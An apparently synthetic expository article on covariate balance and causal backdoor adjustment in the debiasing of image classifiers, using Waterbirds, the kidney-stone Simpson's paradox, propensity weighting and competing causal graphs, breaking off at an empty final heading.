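# Covariate balance and backdoor confounding in the debiasing of neural image classifiers

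## Confounding and covariate balance in the estimation of treatment effects

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into classes. It learns from examples that each have a label (Y), the class it should predict. Problems arise when another property of the pictures correlates with the label. If nearly all the ducks in the training data are on ponds, a network can score well by recognising ponds, but it will then do badly on a duck in a car park. Debiasing methods try to prevent this.

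Statisticians who study medical treatments have faced a similar problem for much longer. Patients who receive different treatments often also differ in age, income or severity of illness, so a simple comparison of recovery rates mixes the effect of the treatment with the effects of those differences. Statisticians usually address this by making the groups comparable in their recorded characteristics, or covariates, before comparing outcomes. Debiasing researchers have applied this method, along with its causal diagrams, to images.

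### The Waterbirds dataset

Many debiasing methods are first tested on an artificial dataset of bird images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs in the CUB dataset, which includes a pixel-level outline of each bird, and pasted them onto scenes from another dataset, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins, mallards and grebes, are classed as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show an ocean or lake, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

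The bird is the core feature (C), the part of the image that defines the class. The background is the spurious attribute (S), which correlates with the label in training but does not define it. A group is the set of all examples with the same label and spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
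| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues report only the total, 4,795, and the size of the smallest group, 56. The four counts agree with both figures. They also agree with the 95% rule, because 184 of 3,682 landbirds and 56 of 1,113 waterbirds, 5.0% of each, are on the "wrong" background. These 240 images are the bias-conflicting examples.

Some of the labels look doubtful. A list of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) puts the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee under "water", though all three are small land birds and the Green-tailed Towhee appears under "land". If that list follows the dataset's own labels, a few of the "waterbirds" are land birds, and a classifier that correctly identified them as such would be marked wrong.

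The ordinary way to train a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model f with the smallest average loss on the training data:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions. Every image has equal weight, so the large groups dominate. A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and wrong on every bias-conflicting one. Average test accuracy can hide this failure almost as well. At the training proportions, a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst.

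With ERM, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average accuracy from ResNet50, a standard image network, but 60.0% in the worst group. Their test set splits each type of bird equally between land and water backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure, and they weight the average to match the training proportions. The network classified all the rare training images correctly, but its worst-group test accuracy fell further when the researchers made memorising harder. It fell to 21.3% with a heavy penalty on large weights and to 6.7% when training stopped after one pass through the data, while the averages were still 95.7% and 93.8%. This suggests, though it does not quite prove, that the network relies on the background for most images and fits the exceptions more or less one by one.

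### Treatments, outcomes and causal graphs

In the medical literature, Y stands for an outcome, such as recovery. T stands for the treatment, or more generally the exposure whose effect is under study, and Z for the covariates.

*Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) introduces confounding with a survey in which people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Richer and better educated people own more books and also see a dentist more often. Socioeconomic position is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed treatment and the outcome. Surveying more people would not help, because the association is real but does not show how buying a bookshelf would affect a person's gums.

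There are two common ways to define "would happen" formally. The first gives each person two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over the population. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the missing one has to be estimated by comparison with other people. Bashir and colleagues add the condition of consistency, which requires the treatment to have the same effect however a person comes to receive it.

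The other notation uses a causal graph. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. For the bookshelves the graph is

bookshelves ← socioeconomic position → gum disease

Omitting an arrow from bookshelves to gum disease is an assumption, just as including the other two arrows is. *Differentiable Causal Backdoor Discovery* (Gultchin, Kusner and colleagues, 2020) defines an intervention on T, written do(T = t), as erasing every arrow that enters T and fixing its value at t. So P(Y | T = t) describes the people who happened to have T = t, whereas P(Y | do(T = t)) describes the whole population after T is set to t. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an espresso machine. The gauge is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but breaking the gauge and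 pushing its needle to zero does not change that pressure.

Prediction does not require adjustment for confounding. Yellow fingertips predict gum disease because smokers tend to have both, and they may work very well for forecasting who will visit the clinic next month. Kaddour and colleagues make the same point about machine learning, arguing that a model wastes information if it ignores a useful association, unless it is constrained to do so. Relying on the association becomes a problem when it changes after training.

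Association can travel along any path in the graph, whichever way the arrows point, unless something blocks the path. A backdoor path is a path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment, like the one from bookshelves back to socioeconomic position and on to gum disease. It carries association unrelated to the treatment's effect. Holding the common cause fixed blocks the path, for instance by comparing only people of the same socioeconomic position. Statisticians call this adjusting for the variable, or conditioning on it.

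A variable M is a collider on a path where two arrows point into it, as in A → M ← B. Unlike a path through a confounder, this path carries no association unless the analyst adjusts for M. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. To put numbers on this, suppose that ear infections and throat infections each affect one person in ten, independently of each other, and that the clinic sees everyone who has either and nobody else. All of its patients without an ear infection then have a throat infection, compared with only one in ten of those with an ear infection. Somebody who studied only the clinic's patients would wrongly conclude that ear infections protect against throat infections.

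Collider bias occurs in real studies. In early data on COVID-19 tests, severe cases were over-represented because they ended up in hospital, and health workers because their jobs got them tested often. Among the people tested, health workers therefore appeared to be somewhat protected against severe disease. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, describes this example and warns that the same bias arises when reviewers restrict a question to hospital patients. Collecting data where the collider has a fixed value is enough to cause the bias, even if the analyst never puts the collider into a regression.

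Adjusting for every available variable is a bad rule because it can introduce bias. Even a variable that precedes the treatment can be a collider, as M is in T ← A → M ← B → Y. This path creates no bias unless we adjust for M. Adjusting for a variable on the causal path from treatment to outcome is also a problem, because it removes part of the treatment's effect. For example, exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol, so a study that compares only people with equal cholesterol will underestimate the benefit of exercise.

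The backdoor criterion, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, states which sets of covariates are safe. A set Z satisfies it if no variable in Z is an effect of the treatment, direct or indirect, and if adjusting for Z blocks every backdoor path between T and Y. Given such a set, the effect of an intervention follows from ordinary records through backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(Y | t, z) P(z)

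For comparison, the raw rate among people who received t is

P(Y | t) = Σ_z P(Y | t, z) P(z | t)

The two lines differ only in the last factor. The raw rate weights each kind of patient by its share of those who got treatment t. The adjusted rate weights each kind by its share of the whole population, because after the intervention Z no longer affects which treatment a patient gets.

Estimating a treatment effect by adjusting for covariates Z requires two conditions. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same Z, the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes: (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T | Z. Choosing a Z that meets the backdoor criterion guarantees this only if the causal graph is correct, which the data alone cannot confirm. Positivity, or overlap, means that every treatment has a non-zero probability at every value of the covariates that occurs in the population. Where it fails,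 nobody with covariates z receives treatment t, so P(Y | t, z) is undefined. Violations of positivity, unlike violations of unconfoundedness, can be seen in the data, usually as an empty or nearly empty cell in a table of treatments by covariates.

### A worked example with kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, followed patients who had had kidney stones removed in different ways, including 350 by open surgery and 350 by percutaneous nephrolithotomy (PCNL), in which the surgeon takes the stone out through a small incision. Treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and PCNL in 83%. PCNL was also cheaper, at an estimated £1,861 against £3,500, so it looked like the better choice.

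The results change when the patients are divided by stone size, with 2 cm as the boundary. *Confounding* (Bottou, 2018) gives the full figures.

| Successes | Open surgery | PCNL |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery did better than PCNL on both small and large stones, but worse overall. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It arose here because doctors tried to reserve open surgery for patients with very large stones, which are harder to treat by any method. Three quarters of the open surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the PCNL patients.

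The causal graph determines which row to believe, which the arithmetic alone cannot do. Glymour's graph has arrows from stone size to treatment, from stone size to success, and from treatment to success. Stone size meets both parts of the backdoor criterion because it is not an effect of the treatment and it blocks the only backdoor path. Bottou reaches the same conclusion by assuming that the chance of success, given the patient's condition and the procedure, stays the same if doctors change how they choose procedures. The figures for each stone size can then be applied to a hospital that chooses differently, but the overall figures cannot, because they depend on the old policy.

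Backdoor adjustment now takes two lines. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones (51%) and 343 had large ones (49%).

Open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3%

PCNL: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 77.9%

PCNL is ahead by 4.6 percentage points in the raw comparison, but open surgery is ahead by 5.4 after adjustment. *Causal Confirmation Measures* applies the same population weights to these patients and also finds open surgery ahead. The adjusted difference has a rough standard error of 3.4 points, so with this many patients it could still be due to chance. Adjusting for bias does not reduce noise, and tends to increase it when cells are small.

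### Propensity scores, weighting and balance

With one covariate and two sizes of stone, dividing the patients into strata is easy. With twenty covariates most strata would be empty. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, showed that a single number can stand in for all of them. The propensity score is the probability of receiving the treatment given the covariates,

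e(z) = P(T = 1 | Z = z)

and adjusting for it removes the bias due to every covariate that went into it.

Among patients with the same propensity score, say 0.6, each has a 60% chance of treatment whatever their other characteristics. Knowing a patient's age and stone size therefore gives no further information about whether they were treated, so the treated and untreated patients with that score must have the same mix of ages and stone sizes. Rosenbaum and Rubin call a function b(z) a balancing score if treatment and covariates are independent given b(Z). The full list of covariates is trivially a balancing score, and the propensity score is the coarsest one, in that every other balancing score determines it. If unconfoundedness and positivity (together called strong ignorability) hold given the covariates, they also hold given the propensity score.

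Analysts can match treated and untreated patients with similar propensity scores, group patients into strata by score, or use the scores to compute weights. Inverse propensity weighting gives each patient a weight of 1/P(t | z), where t is the treatment that patient received. Patients whose treatment was unusual given their covariates get more weight because they also represent similar patients who received a different treatment. In the kidney stone data, the probability of open surgery was 87/357 for patients with small stones and 263/343 for those with large ones.

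| | Patients | Probability of the treatment received | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, small | 87 | 0.244 | 4.10 | 357 | 332.4 |
| Surgery, large | 263 | 0.767 | 1.30 | 343 | 250.4 |
| PCNL, small | 270 | 0.756 | 1.32 | 357 | 309.4 |
| PCNL, large | 80 | 0.233 | 4.29 | 343 | 235.8 |

Each treatment now has 700 weighted patients. Open surgery succeeds in 582.8 of them (83.3%) and PCNL in 545.2 (77.9%), the same rates as before. The two methods agree because the share of all patients who have outcome Y, treatment t and covariates z is P(Y | t, z) P(t | z) P(z). Weighting divides this by P(t | z), which leaves P(Y | t, z) P(z), and summing that over z is backdoor adjustment. With richer covariates the two methods can give different estimates in practice, because stratifying needs a good estimate of the outcome for each kind of patient, while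 weighting needs a good estimate of the treatment probability.

The column of weighted patients shows that, after weighting, both treatments have 357 small stones and 343 large ones. Covariate balance means that the covariates have the same distribution in every treatment group, as they do here. In the weighted data, stone size does not predict the treatment, as if the arrow from size to treatment had been removed.

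When there are many covariates, the usual check is the standardised mean difference, which analysts compute for each covariate in turn:

(mean in group 1 − mean in group 0) / √((variance in group 1 + variance in group 0) / 2)

Dividing by the spread puts age in years and stone size in centimetres on the same scale. A common rule of thumb accepts values between −0.1 and 0.1. For the proportion of large stones, the value is 1.23 before weighting and zero afterwards. A small difference in means can still conceal a difference in spread or in how two covariates combine, so careful analysts check those too. None of these checks uses the outcome, so the analyst can try different weights until the groups match without being tempted to choose the ones that give the most pleasing answer. Rubin (2001) accordingly treats propensity scores as a tool for designing a study, in his case one on the effects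 of smoking with survey data from nearly 30,000 adults.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The 80 PCNL patients with large stones represent all 343 patients with large stones, so a few unusually good or bad outcomes among them can shift the whole estimate. By a standard approximation, the 350 weighted surgery patients provide about as much information as 256 patients with equal weights. The problem worsens as treatment probabilities approach zero and positivity comes closer to failing. If a patient's true probability of receiving the treatment they got is 2% and the analyst estimates 1%, the weight is 100 instead of 50.

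Kallus (2018), in *DeepMatch*, argues that neural networks make this problem worse. They can predict treatment from rich covariates, such as an X-ray in the patient's file, but their probabilities tend to be overconfident and cluster near 0 and 1. A network may therefore predict treatment well and still produce useless weights. Trimming the largest weights helps a little, but Kallus favours choosing weights directly for the balance they produce, without first estimating the probability of treatment.

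For the average effect on the treated, with weights on the untreated, the same paper splits the expected squared error into two terms. One is the squared difference between the treated and the weighted untreated in f₀(z), the outcome a patient with covariates z could expect without treatment. The other grows with the squares of the weights. Imbalance therefore increases the error only when it involves something related to the outcome, and very uneven weights increase it even when the balance is perfect. Since f₀ is unknown, the analyst has to choose a family of functions and balance all of them. For tabular data, simple functions of the columns may do. For images, Kallus points out that matching patients whose pictures have similar pixels would be quite inappropriate, and the method has to learn a representation of the image at the same time as the weights.

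All these methods balance only the characteristics that somebody recorded. A randomised trial balances unrecorded characteristics too, on average, because it assigns treatments by chance, though small trials can still end up with unbalanced groups. The kidney-stone patients were not randomised. Bottou mentions the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could easily have influenced both the choice of procedure and its success. The hospital figures do not include it, so nobody can tell from them whether accounting for it would reverse the result again.

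## Causal graphs drawn for images and their labels

The treatment, outcome and confounder are obvious in the kidney stone study, but an image dataset has no obvious treatment, and researchers who borrow these terms apply them to different things. A survey, *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), cites one study in which the confounder is people's habits of facial movement and another in which it is the tendency of certain objects to appear together. *Improving Weakly-supervised Object Localization via Causal Intervention* (2021) treats an object's surroundings as the confounder, and cites earlier work that did the same with knowledge from pre-training and with momentum, a setting of the training algorithm. Neither pre-training knowledge nor momentum has anything to do with how the photographs were taken or labelled.

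The four graphs below are proposed explanations for why a classifier relies on the wrong part of a picture. X is the image, and C, S and Y are still the core feature, the spurious attribute and the label. U is an unrecorded common cause, such as the way the photographs were collected.

### Causal and anti-causal tasks

The arrow between image and label can point either way. A prediction task is causal if the image causes the label, and anti-causal if the label, or the fact it records, causes the image. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. If a dermatologist looks at a skin lesion and calls it "suspicious", editing the image could change that label, so the task is causal. Predicting a biopsy result is anti-causal, because editing the image would not change the result,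 and the cancer it indicates affects how the lesion looks. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

Researchers disagree about the causal direction between everyday photographs and their labels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) ends with a dialogue between two invented students. One cites Bernhard Schölkopf's view that MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is anti-causal, because the writer had a digit in mind before making the marks. The other replies that most image classification is causal, because people label the pictures by looking at them. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) instead proposes that hidden factors cause both image and label. Waterbirds is anti-causal by the editing test, because its labels come from the recorded species of each bird, and repainting the finished picture would not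 change them.

### The whole image as the treatment

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Intervention for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, want to find the pixels that belong to each object when the training images have only whole-image labels. If most pictures of horses also show a rider, a classifier may mark the rider as part of the horse. Their graph is

X ← context → M → Y, with X → Y and X → M

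The image X is the treatment, the label Y is the outcome, and the confounder is the context, meaning the usual relationships among objects in a scene. The variable M is the form that context takes in a particular image. The backdoor path runs from X back to the context, then through M to Y.

The target quantity is P(Y | do(X)), and the ideal experiment would photograph every object in every context. *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (2023) compares do(X) to a randomised experiment with people showing any emotion in any setting. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (2020) has a similar graph but defines its "background factors" more loosely, as things that affect the image, the label or both. A factor that affected only the image or only the label would not open a backdoor path.

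The confounding in this graph depends on the arrow from M to Y. Without it, context could affect the label only through the image, so P(Y | X) would already equal P(Y | do(X)). Zhang and colleagues defend the arrow by noting that trained networks develop features for context in their higher layers. That is evidence about classifiers, not about where the labels came from. The graph would fit if annotators' expectations affected their answers, for example if they called a blurred shape on water a boat because they expect boats there.

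The visible background S cannot replace context in the adjustment, because it is part of the image X. P(Y | X, S) equals P(Y | X) when S is the background shown in X, and it is undefined for any other background. The adjustment needs a version of context that can vary while the image stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues approximate this with average object masks.

It is also doubtful that intervening on the whole image removes the bias. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, illustrate do(X) with images assembled from patches of other images. No arrow enters X any more, but each patch keeps its original combination of digit shape and colours. They recommend intervening on the core feature instead.

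### The core feature as the treatment

Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*, draw

C ← U → S → Y, with C → Y

The treatment is now the core feature C, such as the bird, and the outcome is still the label Y. The confounder is U, and the backdoor path runs from C to U, then through the background to Y. The quantity of interest is the effect of C on Y, written P(Y | do(C)).

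According to a footnote in the paper, S can block the path in place of the unknown U. This is right given the graph, because S is not an effect of C and is in the middle of the only backdoor path. But it works only if U has no other route to the label. Suppose U is the website that supplied a photograph, and one site's volunteers favour certain labels whatever the background. Then adjusting for S leaves a second path open, C ← U → Y.

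Both C and S point into Y, so the graph fits a process in which annotators look at the pictures and the background influences their labels. But Zhao and colleagues also describe S as unrelated to the class and assume a one-to-one match between C and Y, which they need to balance backgrounds across labels. If C fixes the label, S cannot affect it, so the arrow S → Y should be removed. That also removes the backdoor path, and it is then doubtful that the effect of C on Y is confounded at all.

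Reddy and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing the outcome to the model's prediction, Ŷ. The backdoor path is then

C ← U → S → X → φ(X) → Ŷ

where φ(X) is the set of features the network computes. Networks do respond to backgrounds, so an effect of S on the outcome is now plausible, while the true label depends on C alone. But this is a graph of a trained classifier and no longer of how the labels arose. The paper's measure of confounding between two factors works out as twice their mutual information, which is zero exactly when they are independent. So in this graph, where neither factor causes the other, removing the confounding between C and S simply means making them independent. Reweighting is not always the same as deleting an arrow, as *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows.

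### The label as a cause of the image

*Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) turns the arrow between image and label around:

Y → X ← S, with Y ← U → S

Y might be the object in the foreground and S the type of background. Changing one would not change the other, and their correlation often comes from a third variable, such as the environment where the data was collected. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) applies the same graph to biographies, with occupation as Y and gender as S.

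Treating the image as the treatment makes no sense here, because no directed path leads from X to Y and P(Y | do(X)) therefore equals P(Y). For example, painting a duck over a photograph of a crow does not change what kind of bird the photographer saw. Y can instead be the treatment and X the outcome. The backdoor path is then Y ← U → S → X, and adjusting for S is a valid way to block it. However, this would give the effect of the class on the image, while people who build classifiers want to predict the class from the image.

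The goal is a risk-invariant classifier, which has the same expected loss however the association between Y and S changes. According to *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, the best such classifier under this graph predicts Y from the part of the input that the label determines. For an image, that prediction is P(Y | C). The graph fits biopsy results and digits written on request. It also roughly fits Waterbirds, but the backgrounds there were assigned by a fixed rule based on the bird, so Y and S are linked by an arrow from Y to S instead of a common cause.

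A common cause is only one possible source of the association. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) distinguish confounding from selection, in which an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Y and S. This is collider bias, as with the clinic's patients. For example, if most romantic comedies get at least 100 reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in a dataset limited to films with that many reviews.

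Veitch and colleagues also show that the graph determines how to train the classifier. If changing S would never change the classifier's output f(X), then f(X) must be independent of S within each class in the anti-causal graph, and independent of S overall in a causal task where Y and S are confounded but not selected.

These two conditions usually conflict. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the pictures with water and 1.6% of those with land show waterbirds. A perfect classifier would reproduce these rates, so it would meet the first condition but badly violate the second. A researcher who trained for the second condition would therefore be penalising correct answers.

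### A hidden cause of the scene and the label

Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, return to the whole image as the treatment, but put the common cause further back:

X ← S ← U → Y, with X → Y and C → X

The label is the outcome, U is the confounder, and S is the set of nuisance features, such as background and viewpoint. To argue that U exists, the researchers trained a model to estimate nuisance features from images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These features predicted the label up to eight times better than chance. The researchers reason that nuisance features do not cause the label, since a hand in a photograph does not turn an object into a ladle, and that no collider is involved, so something must cause both the nuisance features and the label.

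That inference leaves out selection and the possibility that the label affects the scene, which seems to be the case in the paper's own experiment with coloured digits. The researchers gave each class of digit two background colours and remarked that "the confounder is us, the dataset creator". But if the digit's class influences its background colour, the arrow runs from Y to S.

The target is again P(Y | do(X)), and observing either U or S is enough to identify it, by one of the paper's theorems. S blocks the path in the graph, but in practice it has the same defect as in the graph of Zhang and colleagues, because a picture of a ladle in a hand cannot also be an example of a ladle without a hand.

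Another problem is that nothing connects C to U, so the graph implies that core and nuisance features are independent in the data. But if hands predict the label "ladle" and the labels are mostly correct, hands must also predict actual ladles. The arrow U → Y could describe a case where annotators see a hint besides the picture, such as the search term that found it, but the search term would also influence which objects appear.

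Mao and colleagues change S rather than adjust for it, using an image generator that produces pictures of a requested class. Ordinary samples from the generator reproduce the associations in its training data. They therefore shift the generator's internal settings by random amounts along 60 directions, chosen without regard to class, so that background and viewpoint vary independently of the label.

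The gains on photographs are modest. On ObjectNet, a test set designed to remove the usual backgrounds and viewpoints, a ResNet-152 trained with these pictures, and with real photographs restyled to match them, reached 39.4% accuracy. It reached 37.4% with ImageNet alone and 36.4% with unshifted samples. With coloured digits in ten classes, accuracy after the colours changed was 8.3% for ordinary training, 11.3% with unshifted samples and 29.6% with shifted ones. However, training with shifted samples lowered accuracy on digits with the original colours from 99.5% to 58.5%.

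The paper also gives limits for the causal effect when some nuisance features remain uncontrolled. From observational data alone they are

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

The argument is that good interventions narrow this range. But the probability of any one photograph is close to zero, so the range runs from about 0 to about 1 and gives little information about a particular image. The accuracy figures are better evidence for the method.

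### Spurious correlation without confounding

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, argue that a spurious correlation need not involve confounding between C and Y. They draw a graph of a network's learned features, with X → C, X → S and C → Y, and ask what links S to Y. If the link is a hidden common cause, the path from C to Y is

C ← X → S ← U → Y

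S is a collider on this path, so the effect of C on Y is unconfounded, and adjusting for S would create bias. This part of the argument is correct.

They then reject the common cause. If C and Y are unconfounded, the relation between them should be the same in every dataset, so they expect a trained network to generalise. They tested this on Colored MNIST, in which colour is associated with the label. Accuracy dropped sharply when the association was 90% in training and absent in the test. They conclude that C and Y are linked through a collider, the network's embedding E, which is its internal summary of the image. They argue that training conditions on E, which opens the path C ← X → S → E ← Y. Adjusting for S should close it, so they weight each example by 1/P(C | S).

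The failed test does not support this conclusion. The theorem is about a classifier that uses only C, whereas an ordinary network also receives the colour as input. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports both cases for its own version of Colored MNIST, in which the association between colour and label reverses at test time. ERM scored 17.1% on the coloured digits and 73.0% on the same digits in grey. The relation between digit and label was stable, and the network failed because it used the colour.

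A common cause can produce the same failure. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes a "confounded" Colored MNIST in which a random variable N flips some labels and also influences the colour. Suppose N flips a quarter of the labels and the colour matches N 90% of the time. The digit alone then predicts 75% of the labels. A network that also uses the colour to guess which labels were flipped reaches 90% accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 10% if the link between N and colour reverses. The effect of C on Y is unconfounded throughout.

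Treating the embedding as a collider between colour and label has problems too. The association between colour and label is in the image files before anyone trains a network, so conditioning on an embedding cannot have created it. A picture's own label is also not an input to its embedding. Labels affect the embedding only through the weights the network learns from the whole training set.

In the original Colored MNIST, the digit (C) determines the label (Y), apart from random flips of a quarter of the labels, and the colour (S) depends on the label. The graph is therefore C → Y → S, with digit and colour linked through the label rather than by a common cause or a collider. The backdoor criterion rules out adjusting for colour because colour is an effect of the treatment, the digit. When colour matches the label 90% of the time, setting the digit to the "high" class gives a "high" label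 with probability 75%, but adjusting for colour gives 61%. Weighting by 1/P(C | S) would barely help the classifier either, since colour alone would still predict 86% of the labels.

Qin and colleagues report average improvements of 1.1 and 0.8 percentage points over six datasets when they add their method to two existing ones. On Colored MNIST, the first existing method's result rose from 60.1% to 62.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 over three runs. They take the gains as support for the collider. But their method also trains on artificially mixed images, and giving more weight to rare combinations could help under several causal graphs. Selection, or a colour that depends on the label, is a better reason than these gains to accept that spurious correlation can exist without confounding.

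| | Zhang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal* | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Whole image X | Core feature C | None (Y, if X is the outcome) | Whole image X |
| Outcome | Label Y | Label Y | None (X, if Y is the treatment) | Label Y |
| Confounder | Context | U | U, linking Y and S | U |
| Backdoor path | X ← context → M → Y | C ← U → S → Y | Y ← U → S → X | X ← S ← U → Y |
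| Quantity wanted | P(Y \| do(X)) | P(Y \| do(C)) | Risk-invariant prediction of Y | P(Y \| do(X)) |
| Can S block the path? | No, S is part of X | Yes, if U has no other route to Y | Yes, for the effect of Y on X | In the graph, but X already shows S |
| Labels it fits | Annotators with expectations about context | Annotators swayed by the background | Classes known before the image | Annotators with a hint besides the image |

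## Weighting the training data when the spurious attribute is recorded

Some datasets record a spurious attribute S of each training image, such as the background, the hospital or the patient's sex, along with the label Y. Joint balancing uses this record to weight or sample the images unequally, so that Y and S become independent before training begins. The classifier still takes only the image as input, so it can classify new images without a record of S.

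### Deriving the weights

An image with label y and spurious attribute s gets the weight

u(y, s) = P(y) P(s) / P(y, s)

where the probabilities are proportions of the training set. The numerator is how common the combination would be if Y and S were independent, and the denominator is how common it is. The training distribution factorises as P(x, y, s) = P(x | y, s) P(y, s), so multiplying by the weight gives

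u(y, s) P(x, y, s) = P(x | y, s) P(y) P(s)

Summing the weighted distribution over all images x leaves P(y) P(s), so label and attribute are independent in the weighted data, and each keeps its original proportions. The weights do not change P(x | y, s), because every image in a group has the same weight. For example, waterbirds on land count for more in the weighted data, but the distribution of images within that group stays the same.

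Cancelling P(s) turns the weight into P(y) / P(y | s). This is the inverse propensity weight from the kidney stone example, multiplied by P(y) to keep the classes at their original sizes. Here the label is the treatment and the background is the covariate. Cancelling P(y) instead gives P(s) / P(s | y), where the background is the treatment and the label is the covariate. So the weights are the same whichever variable is considered the treatment.

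In Waterbirds, 23.2% of the training images show waterbirds and 74.1% have a land background. If bird type and background were independent, 17.2% of the 4,795 images, or 825, would show waterbirds on land. Only 56 do, so each of those images gets a weight of 825/56 = 14.7.

| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 2,729 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.18 | 953 |
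| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.73 | 825 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 288 |

Before weighting, waterbirds made up 1.6% of the pictures with land backgrounds and 85% of those with water backgrounds. After weighting, they make up 23.2% of the total weight on each background, so a classifier that used only the background could do no better than labeling every picture a landbird.

### The cost in variance

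The same approximation as for the kidney stones gives the effective sample size:

(Σ uᵢ)² / Σ uᵢ² = 4,795² / 19,295 ≈ 1,190

The weighted images provide about as much information as 1,190 images with equal weights, a quarter of the actual number. The variance of a weighted average is therefore about four times as large as with equal weights, and its standard error twice as large. The 56 waterbirds on land account for 63% of the sum of squared weights, and each counts as much as 54 waterbirds on water. If one of the 56 is really a towhee in a forest, the labelling error counts almost fifteen times as much as it would without weighting.

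Many researchers give all four groups equal total weight instead. This also makes Y and S independent, but it changes the proportion of each class and each background to one half. The weight of each image of a waterbird on land rises to 21.4, and the effective sample size falls to about 650.

Full balance may not be worth this cost. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work out the best weights for a linear regression with two groups that differ only in their average outcome. If the rare group has share p_train in training and p_test in the test, its best weighted share is

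p* = (p_test + η p_train) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / [n (a₁ − a₀)² p_train (1 − p_train)]

σ² is the noise variance, d the number of features, n the number of examples and a₁ − a₀ the difference between the groups. The formula is an approximation for large n. For example, with 4,795 examples, 100 features, a rare group of 5% in training and 50% in the test, and σ² equal to (a₁ − a₀)², the rare group's best weighted share is 36%, compared with 50% under full correction. More data or a larger difference between the groups moves the best share towards 50%. Holstege and colleagues also learned the weights from validation data when refitting the last layer of neural networks. This generally improved worst-group accuracy, most of all when the rare groups were small.

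### Reweighting, resampling and discarding

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, define three ways to balance classes of unequal size, and all three work for groups as well. Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by its weight:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ u(yᵢ, sᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Resampling leaves the loss function unchanged and draws images with probabilities proportional to their weights, so rare images come up repeatedly. The expected loss is the same as with reweighting, but the two methods behave differently on the small batches used to train networks. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and about one batch in five has none, so with reweighting the updates to the network vary a lot from batch to batch. Resampling puts about 22 waterbirds on land into a typical batch, all drawn from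 the same 56 pictures.

The third method discards images from the larger groups once, before training. Researchers usually cut every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the Waterbirds images. Keeping the original proportions of Y and S would leave about 325. Discarding does surprisingly well in practice, even though both numbers are far below the effective sample size of 1,190.

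### The unconfounded distribution

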